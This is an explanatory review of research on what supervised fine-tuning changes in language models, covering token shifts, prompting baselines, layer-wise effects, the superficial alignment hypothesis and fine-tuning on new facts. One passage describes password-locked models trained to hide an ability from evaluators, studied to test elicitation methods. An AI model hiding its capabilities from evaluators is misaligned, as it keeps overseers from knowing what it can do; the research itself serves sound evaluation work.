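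Over 1,000 prompts, Llama-2-7b-chat and its base model had the same top choice at 77.7% of positions. The tuned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions, and the other 7.8% counted as shifted. The chat model was trained with both SFT and RL, but Lin and colleagues also examined two models trained with SFT alone, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They put the shifted share for all three pairs at 5–7%, slightly below the 7.8% implied by their own average for the Llama-2 pair.

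The shifted tokens mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "cannot" and "sorry". Factual words were mostly unshifted. In one answer about dog breeds, the base model's top choices matched the tuned model's for "Chihuahua" and for the details of the dog's size. The differences were largest near the beginning of an answer. After about the first five tokens, the tuned model's token ranked, on average, better than fifth in the base model's list. Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining.

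The percentages understate the change a user sees. At every position, the base model predicts the next token from the text the tuned model has already written, which the base model might never have produced itself. If an answer begins "I'm sorry, but I", the two models can agree on nearly every remaining word, even though one shifted token at the start may have decided between a refusal and a set of instructions. The models also tend to agree at the many positions where any model has little choice, such as the second half of a long word.

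The ranking also doesn't reflect changes in probability that leave the order the same. If both models rank the same token first at each of 20 positions, all 20 count as unshifted, even if the base model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.6 and the tuned model gives each 0.95. A program that samples tokens according to these probabilities would pick the top token all 20 times in about 36% of the tuned model's answers, but in only about one in 27,000 of the base model's.

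Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that the quality of a base model's answers depended heavily on the sampling settings, while the tuned version of the same model did about equally well under all of them. When the program always took the most probable token and discouraged repetition, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 followed instructions reasonably well with no examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning therefore works in part by concentrating probability on good continuations, so that a random draw seldom lands on a bad one.

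The amount of change also depends on the training method. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares models on competition maths problems after SFT and after RL with automatically checked answers. SFT changed token probabilities at a larger share of positions than RL did. It also more often raised the probability of tokens that were unlikely under the base model, whereas RL mostly reordered the base model's most likely tokens.

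### How far a prompt can go

If tuning mainly changes the style and the first few words, a prompt might achieve a similar effect without any training. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens that contains three worked examples and a general description of a helpful and careful assistant. The example answers open by engaging with the question, go through the main points in detail and end with a short summary.

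The team compared models on 1,000 prompts, of which 800 were ordinary requests and 200 were harmful ones. GPT-4 graded the answers to the ordinary requests for qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT graded the answers to the harmful ones for safety. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 5. "Simple template" means the prompt marked where the question ended and the answer began but contained no examples.

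| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.46 (SFT), 4.47 (SFT and RL) |
| Mistral-7b | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RL) |

For Llama-2-7b, the prompt closed about 92% of the gap between the simple template and the SFT model. With the prompt, the two stronger base models did better than their official tuned versions. The prompt changed no weights, so the base models must already have been able to give answers of this quality. But the graders were language models, which may give higher scores to the engaging, well-structured style that the examples were designed to produce. Lin and colleagues write that tuning may still be necessary for coding, maths and interactive agents.

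The advantage mostly disappeared when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues used MT-Bench, a test in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades both answers out of 10. Of the base models they tested with URIAL, only Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B beat their tuned counterparts on the first question, and Lin and colleagues had tested both models in their original study. Scores with URIAL were much lower on follow-ups. The base version of GPT-4 averaged 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups with URIAL, while the released GPT-4 scored about 9 on both.

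These gaps include the effects of preference training and RL, since the comparison was with the developers' finished models. To isolate SFT, the same team used identical examples, in sets of 3 to 4,000, either as a prompt or as SFT data. With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on first questions. SFT was clearly better on follow-ups, where the prompted model did worse than with no examples. The prompt's examples were all single exchanges, and the model seems to have copied that format too closely. Adding a second exchange to each URIAL example raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44.

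The content of the examples mattered as well as their style. Pairing each example answer with the wrong question lowered Llama-3.1-8B's first-question score from 6.95 to 5.69, below the 6.25 it reached with no examples. With the answers alone, it scored 6.83. A base model can apparently infer how to behave from a few good answers, but it will also imitate examples whose answers don't fit their questions.

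### Which layers change

A language model is a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3 8B and 64 in OLMo 2 32B. At each position in the text, the network holds a long list of numbers called an activation. Each layer adds to these numbers and passes the result on, and the model computes the logits for the next token from the final list. SFT changes weights in every layer unless the developer freezes some of them, but the changes are uneven.

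Harada and colleagues found that SFT moved the weights further from the base model in layers closer to the output. Across models, the size of this change correlated most strongly with the rise in scores about 60% of the way from input to output. From about the same depth onwards, the activations for the training data varied along more independent directions after SFT than before, while in the lower half of the network there was almost no difference.

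Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B and in OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because the developers had released both a base model and a version with SFT alone. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they compared the activations of the base and SFT versions using a similarity score on which 1 means the same structure. The score stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 at the last. The team also fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves and found that the attention weights changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early layers.

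The final layers can move most without mattering most for performance. Suppose the last layer moves by about 10 units in every training run, whether the model's score rises by one point or by eight. At 60% depth, the movement ranges from 2 units in the least successful run to 5 in the most successful. The last layer moves further in every run, but the size of its movement doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones.

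This is plausible because layers at different depths do different work. Zhao, Gong and colleagues tried to read the next token directly from each layer's activation in the 32-billion-parameter model. They succeeded less than 5% of the time in the first 50 layers. Over the last 14 layers, accuracy rose above 60% on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Most of the conversion from internal representations to particular words therefore seems to happen in the late layers. Almost any SFT run has to change the model's choice of words, for instance so that it begins with an answer and stops at the right place. That would change the late layers whether or not the model got better at the task. Getting better at arithmetic requires changes to the intermediate steps, many of which probably happen in earlier layers.

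A change in a middle layer also affects everything after it, because the later layers work on its output. Some of the difference in late activations therefore accumulates from small changes in earlier layers, and would be there even if the late weights had stayed the same.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues suggest that the weights in late layers move further because the training signal is strongest at the output, where the program computes the loss, and weakens as it passes back through the network. This explanation is probably incomplete, because training usually rescales each weight's step, which cancels much of the difference in signal strength between layers. Late layers may also move further because different demonstrations push them more consistently in the same direction.

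Zhao, Gong and colleagues tested whether the middle layers cause the gains by swapping blocks of layers between the base and SFT models. Replacing the first fifth of the 13-billion-parameter base model's layers with those from the SFT model lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.2. Replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are so small that they could easily be noise.

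Their second experiment produced larger effects. They divided each OLMo 2 model into five blocks and put LoRA adapters on only some of them, while keeping the number of trainable weights nearly constant. They then measured accuracy on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K:

| Model | Adapters on all layers | Best middle blocks | First block only | Last block only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 19% | not given | not given | 13.5% |
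| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 37.5% | not given | not given |
| OLMo 2 13B | 27% | 30% | 22% | not given |
| OLMo 2 32B | 29% | 32% | 25% | not given |

Training only certain middle blocks did better than training all the blocks, while training only the first or last block did worse. The gain is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the team tried several combinations on the benchmark and reports the best score for each model. The scores are also low. Olmo 3 Base, a later model with 32 billion parameters, solved 80.6% of these problems before any SFT. The models and test conditions differ, but such a wide gap suggests something in this setup held the scores down, and the advantage of the middle blocks might shrink in a stronger setup.

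*DiaBlo* (2025) reports a similar experiment on Llama 3 8B, with matching results for the late layers but not for the early ones. Training only the first eight layers, those nearest the input, gave the best GSM8K score, 60.67%. Training only the second, third or last group of eight gave 58.92%, 40.47% and 31.63% respectively. The depth that Harada and colleagues single out, 60% of the way up, falls in the third group, which did poorly. In OLMo 2 7B, the best single block was the second fifth of the layers from the input, also well below that depth.

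The three studies support the claim that changing only the last layers isn't enough to get the full benefit of SFT, but they differ on which layers are most useful. This may be partly because they measure different things. Training one block with the rest frozen shows how much that block can improve the model on its own. In ordinary SFT all the layers change together, and the block that helps most when trained alone isn't necessarily the one that contributes most.

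### Similar activations, different features

Comparing whole activations may miss changes in what they represent. Chopra examined this in May 2026 with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model with 26 layers, on arithmetic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Most copies trained on 2,000 examples. On held-out examples, the similarity between activations before and after SFT was at least 0.96 for every task at all three layers he checked, so by this measure SFT had hardly changed the network.

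He then used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding together a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Many features become active for a recognisable kind of text, such as apologies, bullet points or programming code. Google had trained the autoencoders on the original model's activations, and the largest had 262,144 features for activations of 1,152 numbers each. Chopra left the autoencoders unchanged and compared which features were active, and how strongly, before and after SFT.

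The table shows the results for the sentence-comparison task after 2,000 examples, using the largest autoencoder.

| Cosine similarity with the original model | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| Features | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |

The paper's introduction gives different feature similarities for this task, of 0.900, 0.847 and 0.509. It doesn't explain the difference, so the lowest figure could be 0.509 or 0.557, both far below 0.96.

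A small example shows how the two measures can differ so much. Suppose an activation is (10, 1, 0) before SFT and (10, 0, 1) after it. The cosine similarity is 0.99 because the large first number dominates. The autoencoder first subtracts a fixed list of numbers from each activation. If that list is (10, 0, 0), the remainders are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of 0. The autoencoder also sets a feature to zero unless it passes a threshold, so a slight change in the activation can switch a feature on or off.

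The same sensitivity makes the result hard to interpret. Chopra treats a change in the features as a real change in what the model represents. But the autoencoder learned only from the original model, so it may describe the fine-tuned model's activations badly. A random change of the same size might also lower the feature similarity a lot, and comparing the two would show how much of the drop is specific to SFT. The measurements also don't show how much the changed features affect the model's answers.

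The study also shows only what a little more SFT does to a finished assistant, because Google had already instruction-tuned the starting model. Turning a base model into an assistant could change the features more, or in different layers, and larger models may behave differently.

The pattern across layers does fit the other studies, since both measures show the largest change in the late layers. The change is also more complicated there. For the sentence-comparison task, a single direction accounted for 79% of the variation in how SFT had moved the activations at layer 7 and 33% at layer 22. This may be because SFT had much the same effect on every early activation and a more varied effect on the later ones.

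Chopra also concludes that safety training is unusual because it mainly affects early layers. Training on refusals disrupted 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while no other task disrupted more features at the earlier layer than at the later one. However, the method lists the top ten features for each direction of change that stands out statistically, so these totals reflect three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Similarity scores from the same training run fell to 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, which suggests a larger change at the later layer, as in the other tasks.

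## Whether fine-tuning teaches abilities or draws them out

Comparing tokens and layers before and after SFT shows where the model changed, but not whether an ability that appears afterwards is new. SFT could reveal an existing skill through a small change near the output, or complete a half-learned one through a small change in a middle layer. Much of the debate has therefore been about how little training is enough to produce a good assistant.

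*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means the training that fits a model to its users' needs, including SFT. A subdistribution of formats is one of the kinds of writing in the pretraining data, such as forum posts, manuals or advertisements. A base model can produce all of these, and on this hypothesis SFT mainly gets it to write like a helpful assistant. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for SFT.

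### The LIMA experiment

To test this, the team put together 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing instruction dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but responses in a consistent style. From Stack Exchange, for example, they kept only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any in the first person. Thirteen of the prompts they wrote were harmful or toxic to some degree, and they answered these with partial or full refusals.

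"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMa, without preference training or RL. As with InstructGPT, loss was a poor guide to quality, because answers kept improving while perplexity on held-out text got worse. The team therefore chose the final version by hand, using 50 held-out prompts.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been through RL. These were the versions available in April 2023. LIMA did better than the same base model fine-tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples.

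Further experiments supported the idea that the choice of examples matters more than their number. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data didn't improve the grades ChatGPT gave its answers, but filtering the data for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations with more than one exchange to the original 1,000 examples, which had none, raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to converse in pretraining and needed only a little supervision to do it well.

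Most of the test prompts asked for things like advice, explanations or creative writing, and raters judged which answer was better overall. The experiment did not test abilities with checkable answers, such as maths or coding. Team members who had been in contact with the writers of the training prompts wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. The finding that more data didn't help also rests on one data source and one measure of helpfulness. LIMA is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to give answers people like, but it doesn't show that the model has nothing left to learn from more examples.

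### Three arguments from how little it takes

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that supporters of the hypothesis have used three different arguments: that few examples are enough, that few parameters need to change, and that a prompt can replace training.

The argument from few examples now extends to reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that SFT on 1,000 reasoning examples raised a model to the level of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It concludes that the examples taught the model to write out reasoning it could already do, and that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. That last claim is true by definition, since eliciting a capability means drawing out one the model already has, so it leaves open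 whether post-training can also teach new ones. The number of examples is also only a rough measure of how much a dataset contains, since one reasoning example can run to thousands of tokens.

LoRA adapters often have less than 1% as many weights as the model they fine-tune, and *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. In the best cases, training therefore added very little information to the network, and the rest of what the model needed must already have been there.

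The argument from prompting rests on results like URIAL's, where a fixed prompt brought base models close to their tuned versions on ordinary single requests. No weights changed, so the models must already have had the skills they used, apart from anything they picked up from the prompt.

All three arguments infer that an ability already existed because a small cause had a large effect. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can be reasonable. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One demonstration can be enough to show which kind of answer the task requires. It doesn't teach addition, but it could raise the model's score from near zero to near perfect.

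Researchers can also build models that they know have a hidden ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested how well different methods drew it out. In ordinary models, researchers don't know in advance which abilities are hidden. The usual evidence is an improvement after training, which could come from either drawing out an ability or teaching it.

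### What more examples add

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 where the dataset was large enough. The tasks were school maths, coding, instruction following and "multihop" questions, which require combining facts. In one multihop question, the model has to name the government post held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, which requires first identifying her as Shirley Temple.

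Scores kept rising with more data, roughly as a power law:

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

Here D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each curve. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it didn't stop suddenly after the first few hundred examples.

To see which mistakes went away, the team also had GPT-4o check the wrong answers of Llama 3 models for errors of format, reasoning and, in maths, arithmetic. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling with 1,000 examples and with the full training set.

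Raghavendra and colleagues support this with correlations, which are weaker evidence than they appear. For the 8-billion-parameter model on maths, the total number of mistakes correlated with reasoning errors with an r² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the r² for format errors was 0.93, and the analysis compared only four versions of the model. Most wrong answers to a maths problem contain a reasoning error, so the two totals would rise and fall together anyway. Errors also kept falling after the format had settled, which is more convincing evidence.

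In their most direct challenge to LIMA, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself. They then measured each model's accuracy and had GPT-4o pick the better answer using LIMA's comparison prompt.

| | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
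| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right about a third as often as the task-trained model. The task-trained model had also practised the test's answer format, which may explain part of the accuracy gap. But the result shows that preference ratings, the main evidence in LIMA, can fail to reflect a large difference in ability.

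It is less clear that the extra examples taught new reasoning. If SFT raises a base model's success rate on a certain kind of problem from three attempts in ten to six, accuracy doubles, but the model could already solve such problems. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this, writing that models may improve their reasoning or learn to apply it effectively. Having the base model try each problem many times would help distinguish these possibilities.

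The answer also depends on what the demonstrations contain. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that SFT on examples that showed only the form of an answer was enough to teach a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that structure, and that later RL improved the model's reasoning. SFT behaved much as the hypothesis describes, but the examples contained little besides form for the model to learn.

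### What the output layer can supply

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much a model can gain from changes in wording alone. They kept every layer of a Llama 2 base model fixed except the output layer, which turns the final activation into a score for each token. They trained this layer to match the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 Chat, the finished version of the same model. The adjusted model could choose different words, but the processing before each choice stayed the same. Chen and colleagues call what a model can gain this way "superficial knowledge".

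| | Maths, 7B | Maths, 13B | Truthfulness, 7B | Truthfulness, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base model with URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% | 41% | 50% |
| Base model fine-tuned on LIMA | 5.8% | 11.4% | 42% | 51% |
| Base model with new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

Across the two sizes, the new output layer supplied 58% of the chat model's gain in maths and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. It matched the chat model on tests of harmful and toxic answers. Llama 2 Chat was also trained with RL, so these are shares of the gains from post-training as a whole.

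In one maths problem, the task was to find the total cost of some pastries, and the base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, the model correctly worked out the cost of each kind as $204, $160 and $330, but added them up wrongly to get $894. The chat model gave the right total, $694. Chen and colleagues argue that reliable addition requires changes deeper in the network. This fits the finding that training only the last block of layers improves GSM8K scores less than training all of them.

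The example also shows why style is hard to separate from ability. Writing out one step at a time is a matter of style, but it helps the model get the answer because each step becomes part of the text it works from. The base model could evidently multiply 3 by 68 but didn't until its style changed. A change of style can therefore produce a real gain in maths, and only some of the remaining gain requires better reasoning.

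### Telling elicitation from teaching

Both sides in this debate need some way to measure how much a model learned in training. Donoway and colleagues propose excess description length (EDL). They add up the model's loss on each new example just before it trains on that example, then subtract the loss the final model would have on the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it) − n × (final loss per test example)

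If the loss is measured in bits, so is the EDL. Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and each model's loss falls from 5 bits per example to 1. The first model's loss reaches 1 after a single example, so its EDL is 4 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily, averaging about 3 over the run, so its EDL is about 2,000 bits. The two models have the same loss before and after training, but the second absorbed about 500 times as much information. The first pattern is what elicitation would look like, and the second suggests teaching.

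*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and reports that, when training elicits an ability, a few bits in one example can often bring a model to a large part of its maximum performance. However, EDL depends on the training method, and learning a format can cause a large early drop in loss unrelated to the skill being studied. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

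Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask what the model could already produce within a realistic budget of attempts, search and training. The budget matters because a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so in a strict sense it can already produce any answer. If a correct proof has a probability of one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of finding one, and training that makes such proofs common counts as elicitation. If the probability is one in 10³⁰, no realistic number of attempts would find one, and training that makes the proof obtainable within the budget counts as creating a capability.

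By this standard, SFT can do either. When the base model already does something occasionally, training on demonstrations of it makes it more reliable. Demonstrations from a stronger model or a long search can contain responses the base model would practically never write, and the SFT loss raises their probability in the same way. A score after SFT doesn't show which of these happened. The boundary also depends on the computing power available, so researchers with more of it could call a change elicitation that others would call creation.

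### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a measure of cost. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use θ

Here θ is the model's weights, which don't count toward the length of the program. If someone already has the model and a computer with the usual software, the complexity is the length of the shortest message that would let them reach the target score. The message could contain a prompt, training examples or the weights of an adapter, together with the code to use them.

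Each of the three arguments for the hypothesis then corresponds to a way of writing short programs. The team built programs that put a prompt before each question, programs that fine-tune the model on a few stored examples, and programs that attach a LoRA adapter. They used the model itself to compress any stored text, so a token takes −log₂ p bits if the model gives it probability p. A token with probability one half takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Text with high probability under the model therefore adds little to the program's length.

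In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. The team sets no limit for "short" and no minimum score. Instead, they plot the best score they found at each program length.

They tested SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, and the two sizes of Olmo 3, each taken after the first stage of pretraining. With a bare prompt, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, including its code, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That is about 545 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph. The program is far too short to contain the test answers, so most of what the model needed must have come from its weights.

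The same model needed a program of about 1.2 million bits to reach 78.4%, roughly 275 times the length of the program that reached 72.2%. The team's largest programs did not score substantially higher. The next table gives the smaller models' best scores before post-training and the program lengths at which they reached them. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as writing without commas.

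| | Best score, untrained network | Best score, pretrained model | Program length for the pretrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 1.1% | 67.6% | 5 × 10⁶ bits |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | 26.6% | 68.5% | 2.5 × 10⁷ bits |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | not given | 58.4% | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits |

After post-training, lengthening programs beyond about 10⁴ bits made little difference to scores. The best scores were also higher, with SmolLM3 reaching 82.8% on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training makes it reachable with short programs.

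All these lengths are upper bounds, because no procedure can find the shortest program in general, and a much shorter one may exist. This matters most for SmolLM3. Its longest program seems to be a complete set of retrained weights, since three billion weights at 16 bits each come to about 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits. The team gives the size of the maths training data as only 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training could in principle be more than 1,000 times shorter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the same reasoning against earlier work that measured fine-tuning by the size of the change in the weights.

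The drop in program length after post-training could also have causes other than elicitation. Post-training for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, as the team notes, so the models had been prepared for these tests. The "after" models had also been through midtraining, unlike the "before" models, and midtraining alone had greatly improved Olmo 3 7B's maths. The results therefore don't show how much SFT contributed.

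### Whether the new definition answers the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues by making the target score part of the definition. A short program may be enough to reach 72%, while 78% may require a far longer one, which would explain why accuracy keeps rising with more examples. This makes the two sets of results compatible, but it means giving up a claim that Raghavendra and colleagues tested, that a small number of examples is enough to bring a model to its best performance.

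They reply to Chen and colleagues that the output layer is a poor place to look for changes that take little space to store. When they trained only that layer of Olmo 3 7B, the programs were neither short nor accurate. The layer takes a lot of space because it has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. This is a good objection to using the output layer to measure how much information training adds, but it doesn't affect the finding that better wording didn't fix the addition in the pastry problem.

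The new definition also changes what the hypothesis is about. Zhou and colleagues claimed that abilities come mostly from pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches format. The new version is about the length of a message, and a short message can contain something new. The rules of a card game invented last week might fit in 4,000 bits. A model that received them could use its existing ability to follow rules to play a game it had never seen. The message can be short because pretraining supplied most of what the model needs to play, but the rules themselves are still new to the model.

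Program length also doesn't measure how much training it takes to find the program. For maths, the team trained its adapters on 395,000 examples but counted only the size of the finished adapter. The curves of Raghavendra and colleagues are more useful to a developer deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

The restated hypothesis is more precise and better supported than the original, but weaker. It would be false if pretrained models needed programs about as long as untrained models do, which few people expect. The critics don't deny that pretraining matters. Raghavendra and colleagues themselves found that better base models still performed better after fine-tuning.

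### What "already in the model" can mean

Even a model with random weights gives the right answer some probability, so that alone doesn't show that a model has an ability. A more useful test is how much shorter a program for the task can be when it uses the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information a model contains about a task as the task's complexity without the model minus its complexity with it. They can't measure this directly, because nobody knows the shortest program for school maths without a pretrained model. But their best score with an untrained Olmo 3 7B was 1.1%, while the pretrained model reached 67.6% with a program of about 5 million bits. It is therefore reasonable to say that most of this model's ability in school maths came from pretraining.

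SmolLM3's longest program doesn't support the same conclusion. At 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, it is large enough to hold a different, fully trained model of the same size and ignore the original weights, so its length is compatible with the pretrained model contributing nothing. SmolLM3 probably did contribute a great deal, since a much shorter program should exist, but the evidence for that has to come from short programs. Success with a longer program is weaker evidence of what the pretrained model contained, because the program could supply more of the ability itself.

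Between these extremes, the same training run partly elicits abilities and partly teaches them. The 4,358-bit program for Olmo 3 32B mostly drew on skills the model already had. The much longer program that reached 78.4% may have added arithmetic the model lacked or made existing skills more reliable, but we can't tell which from the score. Even if it added something new, the model could use it only because of what it had learned in pretraining.

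How hard an ability is to bring out also depends on who is trying. Someone typing a question cannot reach an ability that takes a megabyte of adapter weights to bring out, but a developer with suitable data easily can. This matters when evaluators try to establish what a model could be made to do, because failing to elicit an ability shows only that the methods they tried were not enough. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have brought out hidden capabilities in models, sometimes long after release.

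## Whether fine-tuning can add knowledge

Testing a model on facts shows more clearly than testing it on skills whether fine-tuning added anything new. A model that gets better at arithmetic may only be using an ability it already had, but it can't use general ability to work out which county a small town is in. If a base model never names the right county in many attempts and the fine-tuned model does, the answer almost certainly came from the fine-tuning data.

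It is less clear what counts as having learned a fact, because a network can store a fact without stating it reliably, or state it when asked directly without using it to infer anything else.

### Storing, stating and using a fact

Storage is the hardest of the three to observe. If a model gives the right answer in three attempts out of ten, its weights probably hold some information about the fact, although the model may be guessing among a few likely answers. Recalling a fact differs from recognising it when someone else states it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that recall and recognition appear at different points in training, in the same order across model families.

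The gap between stating a fact and using it can be very large. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on biomedical and academic facts that the original models got right at most 6% of the time. After training, the models correctly answered at least 97% of direct questions about such facts, but only 5–18% of questions that required combining two of them. For example, to answer which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo, a model had to combine the facts that the embryo expresses the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3.

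To test whether the facts were missing or only inaccessible, the team copied the activation for a word such as "embryo" from one layer into another while the same model processed the same question. This added no information from outside the network, yet it raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the biomedical chains from 12.4% to 50.4%. The team chose the most effective layers after seeing the results, so 50.4% is an upper limit. Still, the gain suggests that in many of the failures the network held the fact somewhere the later steps of reasoning couldn't use it. Dai and colleagues think ordinary training often fails to fix this because the loss is almost zero once the model gives the trained answer, so further training changes little else.

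### Asserting without knowing

Some researchers, including John Schulman and Leo Gao, have suggested that teaching a model new facts through demonstrations could also teach it to assert things it doesn't know. Suppose a demonstration asks where the town of Benedict is, and the model has no information about the town. The person writing the answer, "Hubbard County", knows it or looks it up. Training on this example raises the probability of "Hubbard County", but it may also make the model more likely to name a definite place when it has no information about the right answer. The model could then make a confident mistake when asked about another obscure town, where having learned the location of Benedict doesn't help.

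Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first large controlled test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions derived from the database Wikidata. To establish what the model knew, they first asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four groups.

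| Group | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most probable answer is right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The most probable answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The most probable answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% |

The team then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of Unknown facts and went through each set 50 times. The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Up to that point, the Unknown examples did almost no harm. As the model went on to learn them, it made more mistakes elsewhere, and a straight line described the relationship fairly well:

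accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the corresponding share for Unknown facts. The damage extended to facts the model had known very well. When the training set contained only Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions dropped from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8% after 50 passes.

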